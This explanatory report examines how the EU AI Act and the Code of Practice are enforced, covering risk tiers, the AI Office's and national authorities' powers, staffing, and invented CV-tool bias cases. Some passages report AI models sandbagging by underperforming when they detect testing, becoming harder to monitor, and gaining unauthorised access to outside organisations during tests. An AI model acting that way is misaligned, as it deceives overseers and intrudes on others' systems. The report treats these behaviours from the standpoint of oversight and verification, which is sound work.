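Critics object that the Code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could test equally dangerous models, follow their own frameworks, and reach opposite decisions. The requirement to include a tier that the model has not reached does little to prevent this, because a company can always describe a more dangerous model than its own. The people who set the tier also work for the company that wants to sell the model, and setting it slightly higher can save the company months of work on safeguards.

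In the Code's defence, nobody has yet agreed on the right limits, and a number written into law in 2025 might already be useless. Companies must also justify their tiers, and the AI Office can question the justification. These are good reasons to allow different methods, but weaker reasons to have no common minimum. For the four compulsory risks, the AI Office and the companies could at least agree on a few shared tests and on the result at which every developer must add safeguards. They could discuss this in the taskforce of signatories that the AI Office already chairs, which is supposed to make sure the Code is applied consistently.

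### Tests can miss capabilities

Testers can easily miss a capability that a model shows only rarely. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, a tester who runs the task 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no success.

An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. Whether this matters depends on the task. Somebody looking for a software weakness can often check at once whether an attempt worked, while somebody following faulty laboratory instructions may not discover the fault for weeks.

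More runs solve this problem, but they don't help if the model deliberately underperforms in tests. The Code includes this behaviour in its definition of deception. A model that detects that it is being tested may underperform in all 10,000 runs, and the narrow confidence interval will then be misleading. Testers need other evidence, which they can get by reading the model's written reasoning, examining its internal activity or training it further on the task to see whether hidden ability appears. The Code provides for the access these methods require, where appropriate, but none of them is certain to reveal hidden ability.

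Test results can also become outdated. The Code deals with this through monitoring after release and by requiring a new report when, for example, the model gets new tools. This works for a model on the company's own servers. Once anyone can download the parameters, the company can still find out that its assessment was wrong, but it can't withdraw the copies people already have.

### Vague duties and their cost

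Reuters noted that companies have complained about the burden of the rules. Part of the difficulty is that much of the Code depends on the word "appropriate", and it often asks for methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a company that matches its best competitors may still fall short.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It finds the greatest need for clarification in the measure that divides up these responsibilities, and offers a detailed checklist. Yet that measure is among the most concrete in the Code. It describes an arrangement that companies can copy, with a board committee to oversee the work and a senior manager for risk who does not also run research or products.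 If companies need a checklist for this, they will need at least as much help working out which safety margins are "appropriate".

Some vagueness is unavoidable because test methods change every few months, and a precise list would encourage companies to do only what it requires. But vague duties are hard to enforce. A company with a thin safety margin can say it considered the margin appropriate, and the Commission then has to show why it was not.

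The cost is a greater burden for small developers than for large ones. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, a training run that just reaches the threshold costs about €11 million on the H100 chips from the earlier example. For a company that spends a hundred times as much, a few specialist teams and four weeks of testing add little to the total, and the delay is probably a bigger problem than the expense. For a small developer just above the threshold, the same teams could cost a large fraction of what it spent on training. The Code lets small and medium-sized firms write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for support, but they still have to assess all four compulsory risks.

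## Who verifies a systemic risk assessment, and what part do national authorities play?

Providers don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The office receives the provider's framework and Model Report, and can ask questions, run its own tests on the model and demand changes. Article 88 of the AI Act gives these powers to the Commission alone, which exercises them through the AI Office. A national authority can't fine a provider for a poor systemic risk assessment or make it run another test. But it can ask the Commission to act, and it may be the first to notice a fault in a model, because people mostly complain about the products they use.

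### How an investigation starts

The AI Office can look into a provider on its own initiative and check whether signatories keep to the Code of Practice. Article 89 also gives downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model, the right to complain. The firm with the recruitment tool could complain if its model supplier withheld documentation that the Act requires. The complaint must state the facts, the rules concerned and the reasons for suspecting a breach.

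Since August 2026 the European Commission has run a channel for these complaints and another for whistleblowers who work with providers. Its general complaint form covers only AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, so members of the public have no form for complaints about models. An investigation can also begin with a request from a market surveillance authority or an alert from the scientific panel.

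### From a first question to a fine

The Commission's powers become more intrusive step by step, and each one demands something different of the people who use it:

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What an evaluator must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for documents and information (Article 91) | It needs them to assess compliance | Find the weak point in a Model Report and ask for the data that would settle it |
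| Evaluation with access to the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Repeat the provider's tests, design harder ones and interpret the difference |
| Request for mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | Judge which safeguard would help, and test whether it did |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | It is necessary and appropriate | Work out who depends on the model and what removing it would achieve |
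| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Keep records that a court can check |

Before a request for information, access or measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider explains its internal tests and safeguards. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The evaluator therefore has to distinguish a vague commitment, such as "We will strengthen our filters", from one the office can test, such as blocking 99% of an agreed set of attack requests by March.

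In the earlier example, a company's model succeeded in 10 of 100 simulated cyberattacks, and its release decision depended on an assumption that users would raise that success rate by half. An evaluator following these steps should ask for the measurements behind that assumption and for the logs of some failed attacks. A run can fail because a tool crashed or time ran out, even if the model is capable of the attack.

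If the answers do not settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative. The Office can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. Article 92 allows access through a software interface (API) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Through the public interface, the evaluator mostly sees how well the safeguards work. To measure the model's underlying ability, the evaluator also needs a version without safeguards and a secure place to run the attacks.

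Suppose the evaluators repeat the test with better tools and the model succeeds 16 times in 100. A gap of that size or larger would appear by chance about one time in five, so the result doesn't show that the company's test was weak. If the model instead succeeds 30 times, a gap that large would appear by chance less than one time in 1,000, and the company probably failed to bring out the model's full ability. The evaluators would then have grounds to ask for stronger safeguards.

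Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risk. The Commission can request mitigation of systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. If a company's assessment is thin but nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, the Commission may find it easier to fine the company than to order a better assessment, though in practice it could probably get one through the structured dialogue.

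Restricting or recalling a model is the harshest measure. It works best when the model runs on the provider's own servers, and it also affects every company that has built a product on that model.

The €15 million limit on fines matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of turnover is higher for the rest. A provider can be fined for breaking the substantive rules, giving misleading information, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is punishable on its own. The Commission could therefore fine a company even if its model is safe.

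Under Article 94, the provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure against it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The evaluator's records therefore matter, because a result that nobody can reproduce two years later, when the provider has retired the model, is weak evidence in court.

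### The scientific panel

Few public bodies employ people who can do all this, so the Act created a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission selects them for their up-to-date expertise in AI. They must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and publicly declare their interests. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454 set up the panel. It formally started on 2 August 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), which warned that its work would be delayed. The 60-member panel first met about a year later. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

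The panel's main instrument is the "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or meets the conditions for systemic risk but hasn't been classified that way. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. The Commission can then choose whether to use its powers, and must inform the AI Board before it does. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider if the panel needs it for its own work.

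An alert is most useful for capable models below the compute threshold, which the Commission might otherwise miss. The panel needs evidence to issue an alert, but its members will often be able to test only the public version of the model.

Under Article 69, member states can call on the panel's experts to support their enforcement, and may have to pay fees for the advice. A market surveillance authority could, for example, ask an expert to design a test that shows whether a fault lies in a recruitment tool or in the language model inside it. The authority would still be investigating the tool, and the expert's help would not give it power over the model.

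This arrangement suits small countries, which may need a specialist in language models for three weeks a year and could not justify hiring one permanently. The fee may deter them, though, and there are only sixty experts, about two per member state, whom the AI Office also uses.

### What national authorities can ask for and pass on

The Act connects national authorities to model supervision in three places. Article 88(2) lets a market surveillance authority ask the Commission to use its powers over a model provider if this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own tasks, but the Commission can decline.

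Article 75(3) gives the authority a firmer claim to information. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because, despite all appropriate efforts, it can't get information about the model inside, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office can then enforce access to that information. Within 30 days, the AI Office must give the authority whatever the Office considers relevant to whether the system complies.

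The third connection is incident reporting. Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the national authority, which must immediately notify the Commission, whether or not it has acted itself. The AI Office can then notice that three products from different firms have failed in the same way, even if a national authority has seen only one of them. It can do this only if the reports identify the model and the version, so authorities should routinely ask for both.

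### A national complaint that leads to a model

In an invented case set in spring 2028, a rejected applicant in Czechia complains to the market surveillance authority that the CV tool gives lower scores to people with foreign names. The case is set in 2028 because the requirements for recruitment software do not apply until December 2027.

The authority submits 1,000 pairs of CVs in Czech that differ only in the name. In 620 pairs the tool ranks the CV with the foreign name lower, and in 380 it ranks it higher. If names made no difference, each figure should be between about 469 and 531. The authority then has the firm remove its own ranking instructions and give the same CVs directly to the language model. The gap remains, so the fault probably comes from the model.

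The firm did not train the model and knows only what its supplier has disclosed. It asks for the supplier's bias tests, but the supplier refuses to share them. The authority asks too, without success, and then writes to the AI Office under Article 75(3), describing its test and listing the people it has asked. It explains that it needs to know which languages the supplier tested and whether the supplier has changed the model since the firm's assessment.

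The AI Office may already have the answer in the model's documentation. If not, it sends the supplier a request for information, and the 30 days may not be enough. The Office learns that the supplier tested for name bias only in English and updated the model in January. It then passes this information on.

The authority can now finish its own case, and it orders the firm to correct the tool. The firm is responsible for its tool even if somebody else's model caused the problem, and it should have tested the tool in Czech. The firm removes names from CVs before they go to the model, repeats the test with new pairs, and finds that the gap is gone.

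If dozens of recruitment tools use the same model, the discrimination may be widespread enough to count as a systemic risk. The AI Office can then ask whether the model's supplier considered this in its risk assessment. It can also warn authorities in other countries. The Czech authority has no vote on what happens to the supplier and must keep the supplier's information confidential. The applicant may therefore learn that the tool was faulty without seeing the documents that explain why.

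A weakness of this arrangement is that the AI Office decides which information is relevant to send back, and the authority can't easily object to the omission of a document it has never seen. A precise request reduces this problem, so the authority needs somebody who understands language models well enough to write one. If the supplier had built the recruitment tool itself, the AI Office would normally have supervised both the tool and the model.

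### The first four months of enforcement

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on model providers' cooperation, with mixed results. In March an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, and some accounts date the requests to that day. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP news agency report in The Star, describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

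Most of those companies were probably not asked about systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models received separate questions about safety and security: how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She did not name these developers, and said that some providers had received no safety request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

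Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but it can't be fined for not answering until it has received a further, binding request. Euractiv describes much the same procedure under the AI Act.

The safety questions soon focused on OpenAI, whose models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic, which disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for these providers to get their models under control, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

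Drawing on a report by Euronews, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. Uuk adds that it asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

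Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing the next step, formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Four months after it gained its powers, the Commission said publicly that it had "only sent requests for information", the first row of the table above, and was assessing the replies.

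### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers told the press in October that the Commission cannot act on the summer's incidents because the Act exempts research and testing before release.

The Commission can reasonably answer that the Act covers both companies, because they place general-purpose models on the EU market and Article 2, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to any company that does so. Article 55 requires them to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its use. Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

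Much depends on which models were involved. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of OpenAI's two was Sol, its flagship. If a model was already on sale when it escaped, an exemption for work before release hardly helps the company. For a model that had never been released, the companies have the better of the argument on the wording. (The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses this phrase for planned trials of AI systems, and an accidental escape is a poor fit.)

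If the exemption covers the whole period before release, as the lawyers read it, the Commission cannot ask how a company prevents escapes until the model is on the market. Yet an escape may be most dangerous before release, when developers test models with their safeguards removed and often give them tools for attacking computers.

### What outside verification takes

Suppose a Model Report concludes that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. An evaluator at the AI Office has to decide whether the evidence supports that conclusion.

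Even if the safeguards and alignment training are weak, the evaluator could still agree with the conclusion because the model's capabilities are limited.

If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, that conclusion may not hold for the next model, even if the company changes nothing else. An evaluator therefore has to work out which part of the evidence supports a finding of low risk, because two reports can reach the same finding and need very different follow-up.

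The evaluator should also ask for information the report leaves out, such as cases in which the company's monitoring missed bad behaviour. Unlike most outsiders, the AI Office can demand such examples under Article 91.

Legal powers help less in establishing whether the company's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This matters because a company can report the same clean result whether its tests are good or bad at detecting danger. Suppose an evaluator thinks, before seeing any tests, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a safe model passes the tests 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model would pass 70% of the time, because it recognises tests or because the tests are too easy, a pass lowers that chance only to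 about 7.6%.

The evaluator can estimate the second figure by experiment. Researchers can train a model to misbehave in a known way, give it to the testing team without saying what is wrong, and count how often the team finds the fault. This takes specialists, computing power and access to the company's methods, and it measures only how well the team finds faults that researchers thought to plant.

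In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others ask for this kind of capacity. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about, for example, compute use and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

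### Forty people

In July, Stan put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. In September, the New York Times reported that the AI safety unit had about 40, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. These are probably the same unit. The newspaper also found that limited staff and budget had hampered enforcement.

By a rough calculation, the unit's 40 people can test about 18 models a year. This assumes that each model needs three people for 20 working days on each of the four compulsory risks, or 240 person-days in total, and that all 40 people spend half of a 220-day year on testing. Eighteen models is slightly less than one for each of the Code's 21 signatories, some of which release several models a year and some of which have none with systemic risk. The unit can therefore test selected models in depth, but it can't repeat every provider's assessment. It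 needs the other half of its time to read reports, analyse incidents and prepare cases that will stand up in court.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said after the summer's incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He also thought the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast changes. Asked about capacity in June, Virkkunen had said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports. She pointed to the mandatory powers that were about to begin and to support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to its Mythos model.

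The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser for work that includes testing models. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a planned tender of €9.08 million for outside contractors to help assess the risks of models. Nair, writing for the trade outlet Forkast, reports that the AI Office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff, though these included lawyers and operations staff as well as technologists. Applications were due by 8 September.

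Contractors and panel members add expertise, since they can run tests that the AI Office's own staff can't. They help less with speed, because someone inside the office still has to choose which model to test, judge the contractor's results, hear the company's objections and defend the decision. New staff will need time to learn those tasks.

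## What does a national authority do when it investigates an AI system?

The market surveillance authorities of the member states oversee most products built on AI models, including the CV tool from the earlier examples. Under Article 74 of the Act, as reprinted by Osborne Clarke, the responsible authority depends on what the AI is used for. The authority that checks medical devices normally checks the AI in them too, and the financial supervisor normally checks a bank's credit-scoring system. For AI in policing, migration and the courts, member states must choose the data protection authority or an equally independent body. There is no such rule for recruitment, so each member state chooses which authority is responsible.

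### From documents to source code

Many of the authorities' powers come from the general Market Surveillance Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 (European Union, 2024, consolidated text), which covers products such as toys and toasters as well as AI. An authority can demand documents and technical data, enter business premises unannounced, and buy a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. A cover identity is useful with software because a provider could easily give an inspector a version that behaves better than the one its customers use. Member states may require a court's approval for some of these steps, so the same inspection can take longer in one country than in another.

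The AI Act adds two powers for high-risk systems. Providers must give the authority full access to their documentation and their training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. The authority can also get the source code through a reasoned request, but only if the code is necessary to assess conformity and tests based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Article 74 does not mention the trained model's parameters, which Annex VII lets notified bodies see as a last resort. An authority that needs the parameters would probably have to rely on its general power to demand technical data.

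If a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 requires the authority to evaluate it against all the Act's requirements. If the system fails, the authority orders the provider or another responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Under Article 82 the authority can also order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

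### What authorities can enforce now

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that enforcement of the bans and of the new transparency rules began on that date, with the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor sharing the work. The ban on "nudification" apps and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material followed on 2 December 2026. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, so several powers have nothing to enforce:

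| Power | Systems it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents, inspect premises, buy and test samples | All AI systems | Usable for bans and transparency rules |
| Order correction, withdrawal or recall (Article 79) | AI systems that present a risk | Usable for bans and transparency rules |
| Full access to data sets; source code (Article 74) | High-risk systems | Waits for December 2027 or August 2028 |
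| Overrule a provider's classification (Article 80) | Annex III systems | Waits for December 2027 |
| Receive and follow up incident reports (Article 73) | High-risk systems | Waits for December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Stop or change real-world tests (Article 76) | High-risk systems before sale | In force, but with little to supervise |

An authority that suspects a call centre of using software to read its employees' emotions can therefore already visit the call centre, obtain the software and order the company to stop using it.

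Nobody has to report incidents under Article 73 until the rules that define a high-risk system apply, and the Omnibus delayed those rules. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, published by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, accordingly gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates. One could argue that Article 73 itself already applies, because it is in Chapter IX and the Omnibus delayed only three sections of Chapter III, but even then nobody would have to report before those dates.

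The rules on real-world tests, in which a provider tries out a system on real people before selling it, already apply. But until December 2027 a provider can sell a new recruitment tool without meeting the high-risk requirements, so it has little reason to arrange a supervised test first.

### Systems wrongly classed as not high-risk

Under Article 80, an authority evaluates the provider's classification of an Annex III system if it has sufficient reason to doubt that the system is exempt. If it finds that the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance by a deadline the authority sets.

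The provider faces a fine if it misses that deadline, or if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. To fine a provider for circumvention, an authority needs evidence of the provider's motive, such as internal emails. A provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it on time may not be fined.

Article 80 directs authorities to use the EU database for these checks. They could start by comparing the exempt entries with the companies' advertising, because the Act counts sales material as evidence of a system's intended purpose. This would make it harder for a firm to register a tool as one that only sorts files while advertising that it finds the best candidates.

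### Serious incidents and real-world tests

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident. This is shortened to 10 days for a death, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

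The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. That is too short for a statistical study, so it will often have to decide on partial evidence whether to take the system off the market. It should ask early whether the provider has kept the version that was running at the time of the incident. Article 73 forbids the provider to change the system in a way that could affect the search for causes before informing the authorities, but an engineer may fix a fault in online software within an hour, before anyone has considered this rule.

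The authority must pass reports of fundamental rights breaches to the bodies that protect those rights. For medical devices, and for some Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, these breaches are the only incidents the provider must report under Article 73. They are also the hardest to recognise. A death is obvious, but a provider that finds a gap between men and women in its data can say it has not yet established a breach. The Commission's guidance on such questions was due by August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft that September, and Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft.

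The authority can intervene in real-world tests before an AI system goes on sale. Article 76 allows it to suspend or end a test, or require changes, after a serious incident or if the provider breaks the test's conditions. For example, if three employers were trying out a CV-screening tool, the authority could require recruiters to read the rejected applications too. It must give reasons for its decision, explain how the provider can challenge it, and inform the authorities of other countries where the test is running.

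### A complaint about a CV-screening tool

In another invented case, set in autumn 2028, a woman in Portugal complains that an employer's CV tool favours men.

The authority first checks whether the high-risk rules apply. The provider has registered the tool as exempt, but on its website it promises employers a ranked list of the best applicants. The tool also predicts how well people will perform at work, which is profiling, and systems that profile people cannot be exempt under Article 6(3). The tool went on sale in March 2028. If it had been on the market before 2 December 2027 and had not changed significantly since, the high-risk requirements would not have covered it. The Portuguese authority keeps the case because the provider bought its language model from an unrelated company.

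The authority then asks the provider for its risk file, bias tests and instructions for use. It asks the employer for the tool's logs and results, which it can do because the Act treats deployers as "economic operators" under the Market Surveillance Regulation. It may request only the data it strictly needs. The provider had tested for bias from names and gendered words and found no effect.

The employer's records cover 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The tool shortlisted 30% of the men and 24% of the women, a gap of 6 percentage points. The standard error of this gap is:

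√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0198, or about 2 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 2 to 10 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the interval doesn't show what caused it. The men and women may have applied for different jobs or had different qualifications. The authority therefore breaks the figures down by job:

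| Job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 320 (37.5%) |
| Office work | 100 of 500 (20%) | 120 of 680 (17.6%) |
| Total | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |

Comparing applicants within the same job removes more than half of the gap, because the tool shortlists fewer applicants for office jobs and more women applied for those. The remaining gap averages about 2.4 points, with an interval from roughly −1.5 to 6.3, so the records are compatible with no difference or with quite a large one.

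The authority can establish more from a controlled test than from the records. It takes 1,000 real CVs, removes the personal details and submits two versions of each through an ordinary customer account it has opened under a cover identity.

In the first test, the two versions in each pair differ only in the name and other signs of gender. The tool treats both versions alike in 970 pairs, shortlists only the man's in 16, and shortlists only the woman's in 14. This agrees with the provider's own tests.

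In the second test, one version in each pair has a one-year career break. The tool treats both versions the same in 900 pairs, shortlists only the version without the break in 90, and shortlists only the version with it in 10. The break therefore lowers an applicant's chance of being shortlisted by 8 percentage points, with an interval of about 6 to 10. Among this employer's applicants, 40% of the women and 10% of the men have had such a break, so it lowers the women's shortlisting rate by about 3.2 points and the men's by 0.8. The difference of 2.4 points equals the gap that remained within jobs.

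Even this does not prove unlawful discrimination. The tool does not react to gender itself, so any discrimination would be indirect, meaning that a neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage. EU equality law allows such a criterion if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The authority and the equality body must next establish whether career breaks predict poor performance in these jobs, whether a less harmful criterion would work as well, and who chose this one. An employer might be able to justify the criterion for a job that depends on very recent practice, but would find that harder for general office work.

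The authority can act without settling this question, because its order is based on the AI Act. The provider's risk file does not mention career breaks, although the risk was foreseeable, and its bias tests did not cover proxies for gender. These are failings under Articles 9 and 10. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard on bias, the authority might have had to argue that the standard was deficient, which Article 79 expressly allows.

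The authority must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before issuing an order. The provider objects that all the test CVs came from one employer, so the authority repeats the second test with CVs from two other employers and finds a similar effect.

In the order, the authority must state its exact grounds and explain how the provider can appeal. It gives the provider 15 working days, which would leave little time to retrain a model. The provider instead removes employment dates from the CVs before the model reads them, and the authority repeats the test to check that this works. The provider must make the same correction everywhere in the EU. It may also have to pay a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower if it is a small or medium-sized firm or a small mid-cap.

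The authority never saw the source code. Its tests had found the fault, so it could not have met the conditions for requesting it.

If the provider had refused to correct the tool, the authority would have had to restrict or ban it in Portugal, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It would also have had to inform the Commission and the other member states, which would then have had three months to object. If nobody objected, the measure would have counted as justified and the other countries would have had to act too. Any objection would have required the Commission to decide within six months of the notification. Other authorities could have used the Portuguese test results as evidence without any further formality.

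The authority must take the applicant's complaint into account, but it can't award her compensation or the job. She can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision, and she can sue under equality law.

### How equality and data protection bodies obtain information

The Portuguese authority had to inform the equality body once it identified a risk to fundamental rights. Equality and data protection bodies can also act on their own initiative under Article 77. Before the Omnibus, they could request documents under the Act directly and only had to tell the market surveillance authority. They now send their request to that authority, which must provide the material without undue delay, obtaining it from the provider or deployer if necessary.

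The Omnibus also widened the article, which used to cover only the use of Annex III systems. An equality body can now ask for documents about a medical device, for instance, if it needs them for its work. If the documents do not show whether a breach has occurred, the body can make a reasoned request for a test of a high-risk system. The market surveillance authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the body that asked for it.

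Using a single channel spares providers duplicate requests, and the equality body gets machine-readable material that another authority may already have checked. But the equality body then depends on how quickly that authority works, and "without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline. According to recital 36, such bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly. This helps data protection authorities, which have strong investigative powers, but an equality body without such powers must rely on the single channel.

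### Which systems belong to the AI Office

The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems. The first consists of systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or by another company in its group. The second consists of systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The effect is easiest to see from examples:

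| System | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| CV tool from a firm that buys its model from an unrelated company | National authority |
| CV tool from the model's developer or its subsidiary | AI Office |
| Tumour-detection software from the model's developer | National authority (Annex I product) |
| Control software for a power grid from the model's developer | National authority (critical infrastructure) |
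| Research tool for judges from the model's developer | National authority (administration of justice) |
| Credit scoring that a bank builds on its own model | National financial supervisor |
| AI assistant inside a very large search engine | AI Office |

Systems provided by police and border authorities are also exempt. This exemption is badly drafted, because it covers these authorities and financial institutions "insofar as" their systems fall under Article 74(6), which concerns only financial institutions. The sensible reading is that the condition applies only to financial institutions. The exceptions limit only the first group, so the wording would put a medical device that is part of a very large platform under the AI Office. Systems that EU institutions provide or use remain under the European Data Protection Supervisor.

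The AI Office can supervise providers, but it can supervise deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider. If an unrelated employer uses a CV tool made by the developer of the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the developer and the national authority supervises the employer. Both could therefore open investigations over the same rejected application.

The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority for these systems, plus some additional powers. It can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company cooperate. Providers send it their incident reports, and it is responsible for any outside assessment before sale.

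### Requests to the AI Office, and help from national inspectors

A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the AI Office to act. It sends the request through its country's single point of contact, names the company, and sets out the facts and its reasons for suspicion. The AI Office must reply within four months that it intends to use its powers, or explain why it will not.

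The four-month limit applies only to this reply; the investigation has no deadline. If the Portuguese authority had sent such a request on 1 October 2028, it might have waited until 1 February 2029 to learn whether anyone would investigate the tool. Meanwhile, it could have examined how the employer used the tool, but it could not have ordered the provider to change it. If the AI Office declines, the amended articles contain no provision returning the case to the national authority.

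The AI Office needs the national authorities when it investigates on their territory. Before an inspection, it must inform the authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is based. Its officials can then enter business premises, copy data, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is needed.

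The AI Office can also ask national inspectors to carry out an inspection on its behalf, under their national law, or borrow experts from a national authority if that authority agrees. The Act is not quite clear on whether an authority may refuse to carry out an inspection. Article 75 requires the authority to give the "necessary assistance", while Article 75a says only that it "may" carry out an investigation for the AI Office. When an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist.

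### The case for and against centralisation

The legislature's main argument is coherence. The Commission already supervises the models, and a fault in a chatbot may come from the model, the software around it, or both. An office that can examine the model and the software does not need the 30-day information requests that a national authority has to send. A company that sells the same assistant in 27 countries also gets one interpretation of the law, and a small country does not have to investigate one of the world's richest companies alone. The Commission already enforces the Digital Services Act on platforms and knows the companies.

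The obvious objection is that the AI Office may lack capacity, since its small safety unit is already busy with work on models. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the office was adding 38 people. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the office, but these are subject to the normal budget procedure, so the money is not guaranteed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the office can reclaim its costs where it establishes non-compliance. It would still have to fund the investigations that find no non-compliance.

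The dividing line is also odd because it depends on who owns the model rather than on what the system does, so two identical recruitment tools can have different supervisors. If a firm replaces its own model with one it buys, its supervisor changes, and Articles 75 to 75d do not specify who finishes an investigation already under way.

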